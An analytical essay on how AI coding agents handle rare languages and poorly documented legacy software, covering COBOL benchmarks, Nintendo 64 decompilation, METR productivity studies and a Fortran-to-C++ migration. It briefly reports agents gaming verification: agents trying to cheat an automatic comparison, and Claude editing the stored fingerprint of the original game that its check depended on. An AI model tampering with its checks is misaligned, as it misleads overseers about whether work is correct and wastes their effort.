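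The models are also out of date, since Factory last updated its table in April 2026 and developers have since replaced the leading models on it. The closest thing to a newer result comes from Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which mixes COBOL-to-Java migration with migration between modern languages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led it in late October with 69.83%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. That is far higher than agents scored on migration in Legacy-Bench, but the tasks differ, and modern languages may account for much of the score. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, also from October, reports progress on COBOL migration specifically. Tchourakov and colleagues expect the gap between old and modern software to keep closing. Their data show that COBOL is behind, but they cover only a single month, so they can't show how fast results on COBOL are improving.

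### Decompiling video games

A compiler turns source code that people can read into machine code that a processor can run. Decompiling turns machine code back into readable source code. The source code of a commercial game from the 1990s was never public and the studio may no longer exist, so few kinds of software are as poorly documented. Hobbyists decompile these games to find tricks for finishing them faster, to make modified versions or to run them on new machines.

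Matching decompilation is the strict version of decompilation. The hobbyist writes C code for one function at a time, compiles it with the compiler the studio used, and compares the result with the original byte for byte. If they match, the function is right for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

*Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 racing game, is the best-recorded case. Simon Willison reproduced a progress chart on which the matched share of the game rose from 20% to 25% in the eleven weeks to mid-November 2025, then jumped to 45% in two weeks. Chris Lewis, the project's programmer, had switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and let it run unattended, starting with the simplest functions.

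*The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, by Chris Lewis, reports that the project ran out of easy functions and had stalled at about 75% by February 2026, possibly for good. Claude more or less gave up on functions longer than 1,000 instructions. It also struggled with graphics code and mathematics, including an inverse square root of only 86 instructions that neither Claude nor Lewis had been able to match for months. Of the functions Claude did match, 85% took 28 attempts or fewer. One took 87, but allowing more attempts barely helped and mostly used up tokens.

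Every one of these functions could be checked exactly, so an exact check wasn't enough to get them done. The feedback on partial matches wasn't always reliable. Lewis had also been using a program that makes millions of small random changes to the code and keeps those that raise the percentage of matching instructions. A change could raise that percentage by deleting a function call that the original contained. Claude then built on these bad changes, so Lewis removed the program.

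Three months later, the game was fully decompiled. Chris Lewis's *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* reports that a newer OpenAI model, run at a very high reasoning setting, was the most effective on the last ten functions, which were among the hardest. Other hobbyists also contributed a lot to those ten, and Lewis considered them more important than any model.

Lewis then decompiled the first *Snowboard Kids* in 84 days, compared with 596 for the sequel. AI doesn't account for all of the difference. Lewis (2026) points out in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* that he had two years of practice by then, that the game has 2,145 functions compared with the sequel's 2,995, and that experts stepped in on about 4.8% of the matching changes. A human team had finished another Nintendo 64 game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days.

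The compiler was harder this time. The studio had used IDO, a closed Silicon Graphics product that ran on hardware nobody makes any more. A tiny change in the C code can alter IDO's output in several places, and agents weren't good at predicting how. But whenever an agent discovered a quirk that seemed general, Lewis had it record the evidence in a shared file, and later agents read the file and matched more functions. The exact check had let the agents document part of a compiler that had no manual. It's hard to see how they could have done this without the check, since they couldn't have told a wrong theory about the compiler from a right one.

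By October 2026, AI had changed hobbyist game decompilation enough that decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, said that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and credited recent models such as GPT-6 Astra with speeding this up significantly when people guided and reviewed the work (Koebler, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026). The complaint was mainly about people copying unfinished projects, completing them with AI and releasing versions that barely worked (VGC, *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*, 2026).

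TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent wave of game decompilations to the pass-or-fail check, better tools, and groundwork by volunteers. Many of the games in the headlines had already received five or six years of human work before AI did the last part. Such projects used to stall at that point, so the AI's contribution mattered, but the headlines make the agents look more self-sufficient than they were.

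### The same game with and without a check

Maurice Heumann's attempt to decompile a first-person shooter is closer to an experiment, because the check was added partway through. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, and the decompiled version started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

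In *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), AI agents produced code that was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented logic in some places, dropped it in others, and replaced simple reads from memory with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. Nobody had defined what counted as correct, and the reviewing agent missed these errors partly because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying their changes instead of comparing the code with the original.

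Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original program. The agents first tried to cheat it, Tom's Hardware reports, but by October 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. (Claude had done something similar on *Snowboard Kids 2*. Unable to match a function, it edited the stored fingerprint of the original game that the check relied on, and Lewis had to discard everything done after that. A check has to be out of the agent's reach.)

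The game was as obscure in the third month as in the first, so rarity can't explain the improvement. Other changes may have contributed. Heumann dropped the aim of modernising the code, which the agents had used to justify departing from the original, and the project used a shifting mix of models and eventually more agents. There is also no count of how many functions would have matched after the first month. Still, the agents appeared to make excellent progress for a month before the work turned out to be wrong. This is close to what Factory saw in COBOL, although this project used C++, one of the most common programming languages.

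### Rarity or checkability?

AI has improved quickly at decompilation, even though the task is rare and almost entirely undocumented. This is evidence that rarity alone doesn't make AI lag permanently. The decompilation of *Snowboard Kids 2* went from 25% to finished between November 2025 and May 2026, using models from roughly the same period as those that failed most of Legacy-Bench, so model age doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

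This comparison doesn't establish that silent errors slow AI progress on COBOL, because game decompilation and COBOL work differ in too many other ways. Game decompilation produces C, which models know well, and more than a hundred pieces of the first *Snowboard Kids* came from Nintendo libraries whose source is available online. The original machine code also records exactly what the game does, whereas someone changing a payroll rule has no such record of what the new program should do.

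Legacy-Bench can't settle the matter alone, because its COBOL tasks combine scarce training data with silent errors. Tchourakov and colleagues themselves offer both explanations, saying that COBOL bugs are silent and also that the language is the bottleneck. The scores in other languages help a little:

| Language | Share of tasks | Highest score in the write-up | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 6% | 81.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
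| Java 7 | 32% | 54.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| COBOL | 46% | 34.8% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| C89 | 5% | 34.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The amount of public code doesn't explain the order, since it would put C near the top and BASIC well below Java. A C program can corrupt its own memory and keep running without reporting an error, which fits the idea that silent errors hold back AI performance. But BASIC and C89 each have at most a few dozen tasks if the total is in the hundreds, and the BASIC tasks may simply be easier.

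Other results point towards missing knowledge. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34.8% on COBOL and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1%. The errors were equally silent for both, so one of them either knew more COBOL or was better at checking its own work. Fortran is another case. Agents moved Fortran programs to C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, and Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in writing the old language, not in understanding it. (They also note that the agent can validate its work better in C++, which brings checkability back in.)

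The clearest evidence that missing knowledge is an obstacle comes from Grape Up, a software company that tested 21 models on COBOL and PL/I, another old mainframe language. Some tasks involved the preprocessor, which inserts shared pieces of text into a program before it compiles. Giving the company's recommended models selected reference material raised their pass rate on the COBOL version of these tasks from 33% to 92%, with no further training, so silent errors can't have been the main obstacle there. However, a reference text can supply preprocessor rules more readily than it can supply the right amount of a health deduction.

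Scarce training data and the lack of visible errors are probably both at work, in proportions that vary with the task. A fairly simple experiment could separate them by running the same agents on the same COBOL tasks under four conditions: with no added help, with a good COBOL reference, with a tool that reports whether the output is correct, and with both. If the reference accounts for most of the improvement, the main problem is scarce training data; if the tool does, it is the lack of visible errors. Java would provide a useful second comparison, since Legacy-Bench includes a Java billing program that reads bytes in the wrong order and corrupts phone records without raising an error. Comparing scores on such tasks with scores on Java bugs that cause crashes would show how much the lack of visible errors hurts performance in a language well represented in training data.

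For some legacy work, the owner can build the missing check. TechSpot notes that the method behind matching decompilation also works for a bank's overnight jobs, as long as someone can run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the outputs. Espinasse and colleagues' agent had no such check. The comparison is weaker than a byte-for-byte match because it misses any case not in the data, and it works only when the new program is supposed to behave like the old one.

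## What happens when the needed knowledge was never written down

A bank can check a new program against the old one without knowing why the old one works as it does, but it needs to know why if it wants different behaviour. For example, if a payroll program adds 3% to the pay of everyone whose job code begins with K, and the bank asks an agent to simplify the pay rules, someone needs to know why that rule exists.

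The agent can read the code to learn who qualifies for the 3%, how the program rounds it, and which later calculations use it. Other facts emerge only when the program runs. The number of people who got the supplement last month depends on the data, and how the program treats a blank job code may depend on the compiler or on a setting stored elsewhere. Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. The supplement may come from a union agreement that has lapsed. A pension provider may have a spreadsheet that breaks if the supplement loses its own line in the output. The manager who approves changes may turn down anything that alters the layout of payslips.

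Reading and running a program can't reliably reveal what only people know, because a mistake in the code looks the same as a deliberate choice. If a program underpays by a cent, the shortfall could be a bug or part of a settlement. Old emails, tickets and review comments can sometimes explain a strange rule, and an agent with access to the company's other programs may find the one that depends on a quirk. How much knowledge is effectively unwritten therefore depends partly on which records and programs the owner lets the agent open.

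### What context is worth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, calls this kind of knowledge "context". It defines context as information that experienced employees use for a task but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. In the paper's example, a maintainer (someone responsible for a piece of software) who is fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

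To test their results on real work, the researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's private code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. METR staff had recorded how long each took them. Outside contractors attempted four of the six, and agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all of them. Maintainers graded the results by hand, from 0 for a change that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could accept as it stood.

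| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the extra time was between 64 and 93 minutes in every case. This looks more like a fixed delay while they got oriented than a multiplier that would apply to any task, so it would matter much less on a job that takes a week. Four short issues aren't enough to confirm this, though, and on the longest one the contractor handed in work that still needed changes.

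Only part of the extra time was due to unwritten knowledge. Some contractors had to find out what DVC was, though the tool has public documentation. The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files, and the agents never completed it in about 30 runs.

Overall, the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A one-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer an hour, which may take a maintainer only a few minutes. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may need less help. For a lot of legacy software, the newcomer is the fairer comparison. If everyone who understood a payroll system has retired, the owner can only hire newcomers, so an agent that works at a newcomer's level does as well as the people available.

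Kwa and colleagues also rated their benchmark tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties each one had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. With each extra point, agents' success rate was about 8% lower than task length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

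However, AI performance improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Success rates on tasks that take a person less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This supports the late-arrival view, but only for fairly mild messiness. The researchers confirmed that a person could do every task from the instructions given, so no task depended on unwritten knowledge.

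### Experienced developers with and without AI

Early in 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who have a great deal of undocumented knowledge about their projects. Each developer listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, and the developers recorded how long it took. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

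METR's researchers proposed unwritten context as one of several likely causes. A developer with years on a project has expectations that an AI tool has no access to, and must spend time correcting output that doesn't meet them. The trial can't show how much this mattered, because METR randomised the use of AI but not the amount of context it had.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were an unreliable guide to how much AI was now helping. METR's (2026) raw estimates are an 18% reduction in time for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for the new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a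 9% increase), so both are consistent with no effect.

The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing, which probably makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

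METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models do make developers materially faster. That seems right, since selection probably makes the measured speed-up too low. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

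If unwritten context had been what slowed the developers down, it evidently wasn't a fixed obstacle. The returning developers went from a probable slowdown to a probable speed-up in less than a year, and nobody had written down what they knew in the meantime. The new developers are another awkward fact for that explanation. Their projects included smaller and less mature ones, which should have less accumulated lore, yet their estimated speed-up was smaller. (The intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.)

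METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that avoided the selection problem by giving all participants the same task. They had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. But a task that people can start without knowing the project has hardly any unwritten context, so this design can't measure what such context contributes.

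### Passing the tests and getting merged

When someone submits a change to an open-source project as a pull request, a maintainer reads it and either merges it or asks for more work. The maintainer considers more than test results. Some of the maintainer's standards are written in the project's guidelines, some are visible in the surrounding code, and some have never been put into words.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared hidden tests with human review on 18 issues from two of the first trial's repositories. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes in detail and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. The four that had passed the hidden tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average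 of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

The agent could have discovered most of the missing requirements, without having to guess, by looking at how earlier changes were done. METR had checked that the issues needed no private information, and the projects are well documented and their discussions are public. The agent had the same sort of trouble as the agents that wrote their own versions of Rails functions, because nothing failed when it didn't look.

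In the latest of these comparisons, published in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing who wrote each one. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

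The maintainers objected to some changes because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and to others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. Unwritten preferences can explain the complaints about style and conventions, but the other two are ordinary faults that the tests missed. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how much the agents lost by not knowing the maintainers' preferences.

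Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted, partly because the reviewers didn't have their usual automatic checks and the issues were old. METR also attributes some of it to subjective judgement. Where two competent maintainers would disagree about a change, there is no unwritten standard for an agent to learn.

The study doesn't establish whether the gap between the test pass rate and maintainer acceptance is closing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. The evidence for the size of the gap is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on these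 issues of about 50 minutes when judged by tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors get comments and revise their work. Review comments are one way unwritten knowledge gets written down. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the exchange with reviewers converged on what the reviewers expected. METR therefore doesn't treat its result as a limit on what the models can do, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

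Data from real projects suggest that a gap between agents and people remained in 2026. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to make software faster and collected up to June. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests. The agents wrote most of those fixes. Neither comparison is like for like, because people may give agents different work from what they do themselves.

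Writing down a reviewer's standards is possible but laborious. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks. More than 20 maintainers helped define the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says the work took 40 hours per task, or 6,000 hours in all. The criteria are specific to those tasks and projects, so a company would have to start again to write criteria for its own software.

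Some standards are harder to put into a list. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of them useful. The models may not have known what METR needed, or they may have had poor ideas, and the result doesn't show which.

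### Migrating 40,000 lines without a test suite

Some companies are already using AI to modernize poorly documented software, without waiting for this kind of research. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes one such project in unusual detail. The French AI company helped a European energy operator move a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. The simulator had 40,000 lines of code, no test suite, and documentation scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

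Fortran 77 makes a program hard to follow. Variable names have at most six characters. Different parts of the program share data through blocks of global memory, so a routine can change a value that a distant routine relies on. The language also infers a variable's type from the first letter of its name, so a misspelled name silently creates a new variable where a modern compiler would report an error.

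Before agents translated any code, Mistral added routines that saved snapshots of the Fortran program's internal values at intermediate points, and built a test framework that loaded them into the C++ version for comparison. If the old program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, the new code had to produce the same number from the same inputs. The operator's reservoir engineers identified the critical intermediate points. Agents later added more snapshots and used them to check each module.

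Mistral next documented the program. It wrote a parser that worked out which routine calls which and arranged the routines as a tree. It then started more than a hundred agents on the routines that call no others and worked up the tree. Each agent documented its routine, using the old PDFs where relevant, and submitted the result as a pull request. Another agent checked for new pull requests on a schedule, reviewed them and ordered corrections.

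The translation took three attempts. In the first, each agent had one Fortran routine and complete freedom. The code worked after a week, but it was Fortran in C++ syntax, with the same global data and the same jumps. For the second attempt, Mistral divided the work on each module between a planner, a coder, a tester and a code quality reviewer. The code was much better, but the agents would eventually hit a bug, try a few fixes and stall. In the third attempt, which worked, a person ran coder, tester and reviewer agents one module at a time and stepped in when they got stuck.

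Mistral sells the tools and services used, and it doesn't report the cost, the hours of human work or the number of errors found afterwards. One successful project is also weak evidence of how often such projects fail. But Mistral does describe its first two attempts, which are the most informative part and which a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out. The first attempt produced working code that nobody wanted, because the numerical comparison didn't test whether a C++ programmer could maintain it.

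Nobody had to know what the simulator was supposed to calculate, because the new program's results could be compared with the old one's. But the comparison couldn't show which of the old results were wrong. If somebody misspelled a variable in 1985 and the simulator has slightly underestimated pressure ever since, a faithful migration preserves the error. Someone who knows how gas behaves underground would have to notice it.

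### Can agents write the missing documentation?

There is a good case that old software will soon stop being poorly documented. Agents can now read an entire codebase, including its repetitive modules, without getting bored. On this view, a company needs to pay for the reading only once, because every later agent can use the first correct explanation, as happened with the shared notes on the Nintendo 64 compiler.

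A test by Swimm, a company that works on understanding legacy applications, shows how badly a single pass can go. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes the test. The team took two programs that the US government had used to calculate Medicare payments and removed the explanatory comments to make the test more realistic. They then ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three times on each program, asking it to list every business rule.

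The agent mentioned between 69% and 86% of the paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code) in the smaller program, which has 4,692 lines, and between 24% and 35% in the larger one, which has 18,835. None of the three runs extracted any rules from the 70-line paragraph that decides whether the larger program pays a claim. The runs found between 140 and 226 rules in the larger program, and the longest list contained nine wrong dollar amounts, such as a limit of $1,300 that should have been $1,288.

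Swimm also audited 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program. Twenty descriptions were too vague to mean anything, eleven left out a condition, and seven were misattributed, such as one that dated a 2019 feature to 2016. If those groups don't overlap, about 14% of the rules were defective. If errors are also independent, the five rules behind a change would all be correct only about half the time. All of this knowledge was in the code, so it should have been easier to recover than knowledge that was never written down.

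Rosenbaum argues that the problem is structural because an agent chooses what to read next based on what it has already read. It therefore can't detect what it has missed, and a better prompt can't change that. He recommends that ordinary software parse the whole program first and that AI only put the findings into words. Swimm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the article doesn't report how such a tool did on the same two programs.

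The argument about coverage holds for a single agent but is weaker against agents in general. Mistral's parser produced a complete list of routines before the first agent started, so no routine could drop out unnoticed. Each run in Swimm's test used about 70 tool calls, while Mistral assigned more than a hundred agents to a program about twice the size of Swimm's larger one. A complete list doesn't make the explanations accurate, however. Mistral gives no error rate for its documentation, and a wrong explanation can do more damage than a missing one because later agents may trust it, as the reviewing agent did in Maurice Heumann's game project.

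A coding agent with access to a company's code may still not use it. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test by DesignVerse, a Romanian startup, on 15 private codebases in industries such as banking, aviation and defence. Each was 15 to 20 years old and had more than a million lines, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. Two popular coding agents could open the whole repository but used the company's own components in only 55% to 59% of tasks. In the rest, they invented something or chose a public alternative. DesignVerse's own system, which looks up relevant code and business documents before each call to the model, used the internal components 92% of the time.

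DesignVerse sells that system, and it ran on a different model from the other two, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the added material. The test also provides little evidence about knowledge that only people have, since the components were in the repository and the two agents lacked a reason to look for them. A better search or a page of instructions might fix that, so this gap looks temporary.

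There is therefore a strong case for having AI document anything that can be learned from the code or the running program. Current agents make too many mistakes for a single unchecked reading to be reliable, but a parser can catch omissions, and a comparison with the old program can catch many wrong explanations. Such documentation covers most of what a migration needs if the owner is willing to keep every quirk of the old program.

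Changing a rule takes more knowledge than documenting it. An agent can document with perfect accuracy that employees with job codes beginning with K get 3% more, but that doesn't establish whether the bank may stop paying it. If the union agreement survives in a filing cabinet, somebody can scan it. If only one retired payroll clerk remembers it, somebody has to find the clerk and ask, which a better model doesn't make easier.

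## How fast gaps close when developers aim at them

A shortage of COBOL examples is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge that exists only in a retired payroll clerk's memory, which nobody can train a model on. Developers can collect more examples, have another model write some, or give the model more practice. On 19 October 2026, OpenAI published results suggesting that a large gap of this kind can close within one generation of models.

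Developers and business customers had told OpenAI that coding models often struggled with programming languages with few learning resources, according to *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026), the Japanese version of the company's announcement. OpenAI then built two tests to measure its progress, one of writing new software and one of migrating old software.

### A database in 20 languages

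In the first test, MultiLangBench, a model must build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages, including COBOL and Fortran. The engine must accept commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and give the same answers as SQLite, a small free database program that runs inside phones, web browsers and many other products.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, passed an average of 26.8% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed 87.4%, a figure that Daws (2026) also reports in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*. The improvement is very large whether measured in percentage points, failed tests or log-odds. The pass rate rose by 60.6 percentage points, and the share of failed tests fell by 83%, from 73.2% to 12.6%. The log-odds of passing rose by 2.9, which is about a 19-fold increase in the odds.

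An average over 20 languages can hide very different patterns. Sol would score 26.8% whether its databases passed about a quarter of the tests in every language or passed 89% in six languages and failed to start in the other fourteen. In the second case, fixing one basic fault could raise the score a lot, because a database that can't create a table fails nearly every other test too.

MultiLangBench isolates the rarity of the language well. The problem is the same in all 20 languages, and it is about as well documented as software gets. SQLite's source code is public, its manual describes its commands and file format in detail, and the graders can find the right answer to any query by running SQLite. Like the zip readers that Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote in MoonBit, the databases are unusual only in their language. The benchmark is therefore a good test of handling unfamiliar syntax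 and libraries, but it doesn't test handling undocumented behaviour.

An agent may not have to write much of the rare language itself. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages*, Vaughan (2026) reports that the strongest agents in Sharma, Thorat and Chopra's tests routinely wrote programs in a language they knew well to generate the code in the unfamiliar one. If an agent can do this on MultiLangBench, its COBOL score partly measures its skill in Python.

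In OpenAI's second test, a model has to translate an existing COBOL program into another language while keeping its behaviour. This is closer to what a bank would pay for, and the model has to recover business rules from the code. But as with Mistral's migration of the reservoir simulator, the work can be done without knowing why the rules exist.

OpenAI wrote both tests and decided when to publish them. A company presenting a new model will naturally prefer a test on which the model has improved a lot. That doesn't make the results wrong, but results from someone with no model to sell are a useful check.

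### An independent test of migration

Vals AI, which evaluates other companies' models, ran version 1.0 of its Code Migration benchmark until late October. The benchmark gives an agent a working program in a sandbox with no internet access, and the agent has to rewrite the program in another language. Hidden tests then compare the behaviour of the two programs. A separate checker scores as zero any submission that wraps the original program, hardcodes the expected outputs or stays in the old language.

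Thirty of the benchmark's 40 source projects are open-source programs in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, and the agent translates each into the other four languages. The remaining ten are COBOL projects, which the agent translates into Java. Some are open source and some are synthetic business systems, and they involve file formats, overnight jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

All 40 projects count equally, so COBOL makes up a quarter of the overall score. Subtracting the modern-language part gives the COBOL score to within about 0.2 points:

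| Model | Tests passed, modern languages | Tests passed, COBOL to Java |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5% | about 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 19.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5% | 68.5% |

Google's cheaper Flash models passed none of the COBOL tests in the December 2025 version and more than two-thirds a few versions later. Their score on modern languages only tripled over the same versions. The late-arrival view predicts this pattern.

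OpenAI's models show no gain on COBOL from GPT-5.5 to Astra, almost certainly because scores have hit a ceiling. Of the 79 models on the leaderboard, 25 have a COBOL score that works out to 70%, within rounding, and none scores higher. Several others are very close to 60%. The simplest explanation is that models tend to pass either all of a project's tests or none, and that every model fails the same three of the ten projects. Those three could be extremely hard, or their tests could be faulty. Either way, this part of the benchmark can't show whether Astra is better than Sol at COBOL.

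It also can't show that COBOL is easier than Rust. The COBOL projects may be simpler, and the agent only has to read COBOL and write Java. Tchourakov and colleagues found that migrations rarely worked on Legacy-Bench, even with models as recent as GPT-5.4, so the results evidently depend heavily on which projects are chosen.

The modern languages leave more room for improvement, and OpenAI's models nearly tripled their score on them between GPT-5.4 and Astra. But these scores give partial credit. According to Vals AI, Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 modern-language migrations but didn't pass every test on any of them. Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced six programs, though its average was lower. MultiLangBench also reports the average share of tests passed, so its 87.4% is not the share of databases that worked, and a database that answers one query in eight incorrectly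 is not usable.

Good migrations have also become cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.9% overall at $24.54 per test, and GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 65.1% at $6.51.

Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which uses a different harness (Pi) and revised tests. Scores from the two versions don't belong on the same trend line, because the same model could score higher on the new version.

### The same two models on other work

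If GPT-6 Astra were much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at all programming, its gain on MultiLangBench would be weak evidence about rare languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives both models' scores on several other tests. The table also includes the modern-language part of Vals AI's benchmark.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% | 0.07 |
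| FrontierCode Extended | 60.6% | 64.5% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% | 0.84 |
| Code Migration, modern languages | 47.2% | 67.5% | 38% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's internal database migrations | 42.7% | 63.9% | 37% | 0.87 |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 73% | 1.76 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% | 1.84 |
| MultiLangBench | 26.8% | 87.4% | 83% | 2.94 |

The gain on MultiLangBench is the largest by every measure. Astra hardly improved on Sol on DeepSWE and FrontierCode, the two tests closest to everyday software development. So for this pair of models, performance improved much faster in rare languages than on routine work, which is the opposite of what the lasting-lag view predicts.

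The contrast is probably less stark than it looks from the scores. On DeepSWE, four of the six models OpenAI lists score within 1.4 points of each other, so the test may have little room left to show progress. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction not to create unnecessary test files, so even the small gain there isn't due to the model alone.

The middle of the table is more informative. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra started from a level similar to MultiLangBench and gained 42 points. Anthropic's models made a similar jump on that test, from 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Large gains from a low starting point were therefore fairly common in this generation of models, including on work that has nothing to do with rare languages. (OpenAI may have aimed at some of those tests too.)

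These tests differ from MultiLangBench in length, difficulty and scoring as well as in language, so none of them is a matched comparison. A proper control would have both models build the same database in Python, with the same tests and harness.

### Making up for missing examples

Researchers have been trying to close the gap for rare programming languages for several years. Their basic approach is to use plentiful data to produce the kind that is scarce. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called MultiPL-T.

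Suppose the plentiful material includes a Python function that counts the vowels in a word. A model first writes tests for it, such as checking that "banana" gives 3. It then translates the function into a rare language such as Racket, usually making several attempts. Ordinary software translates the tests, which is easy because they consist only of inputs and expected outputs. The researchers keep the translations that pass as training examples and discard the rest. The model can start out quite bad at Racket, since the tests remove most of its mistakes.

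Models with this extra training beat other specially trained versions of the same base models in Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket. Cassano and colleagues also found the method considerably more efficient and effective than training for longer. One drawback is that the examples are Python programs in another syntax, so they teach a model how to write a loop in Racket but not what experienced Racket programmers write or which problems they use the language for.

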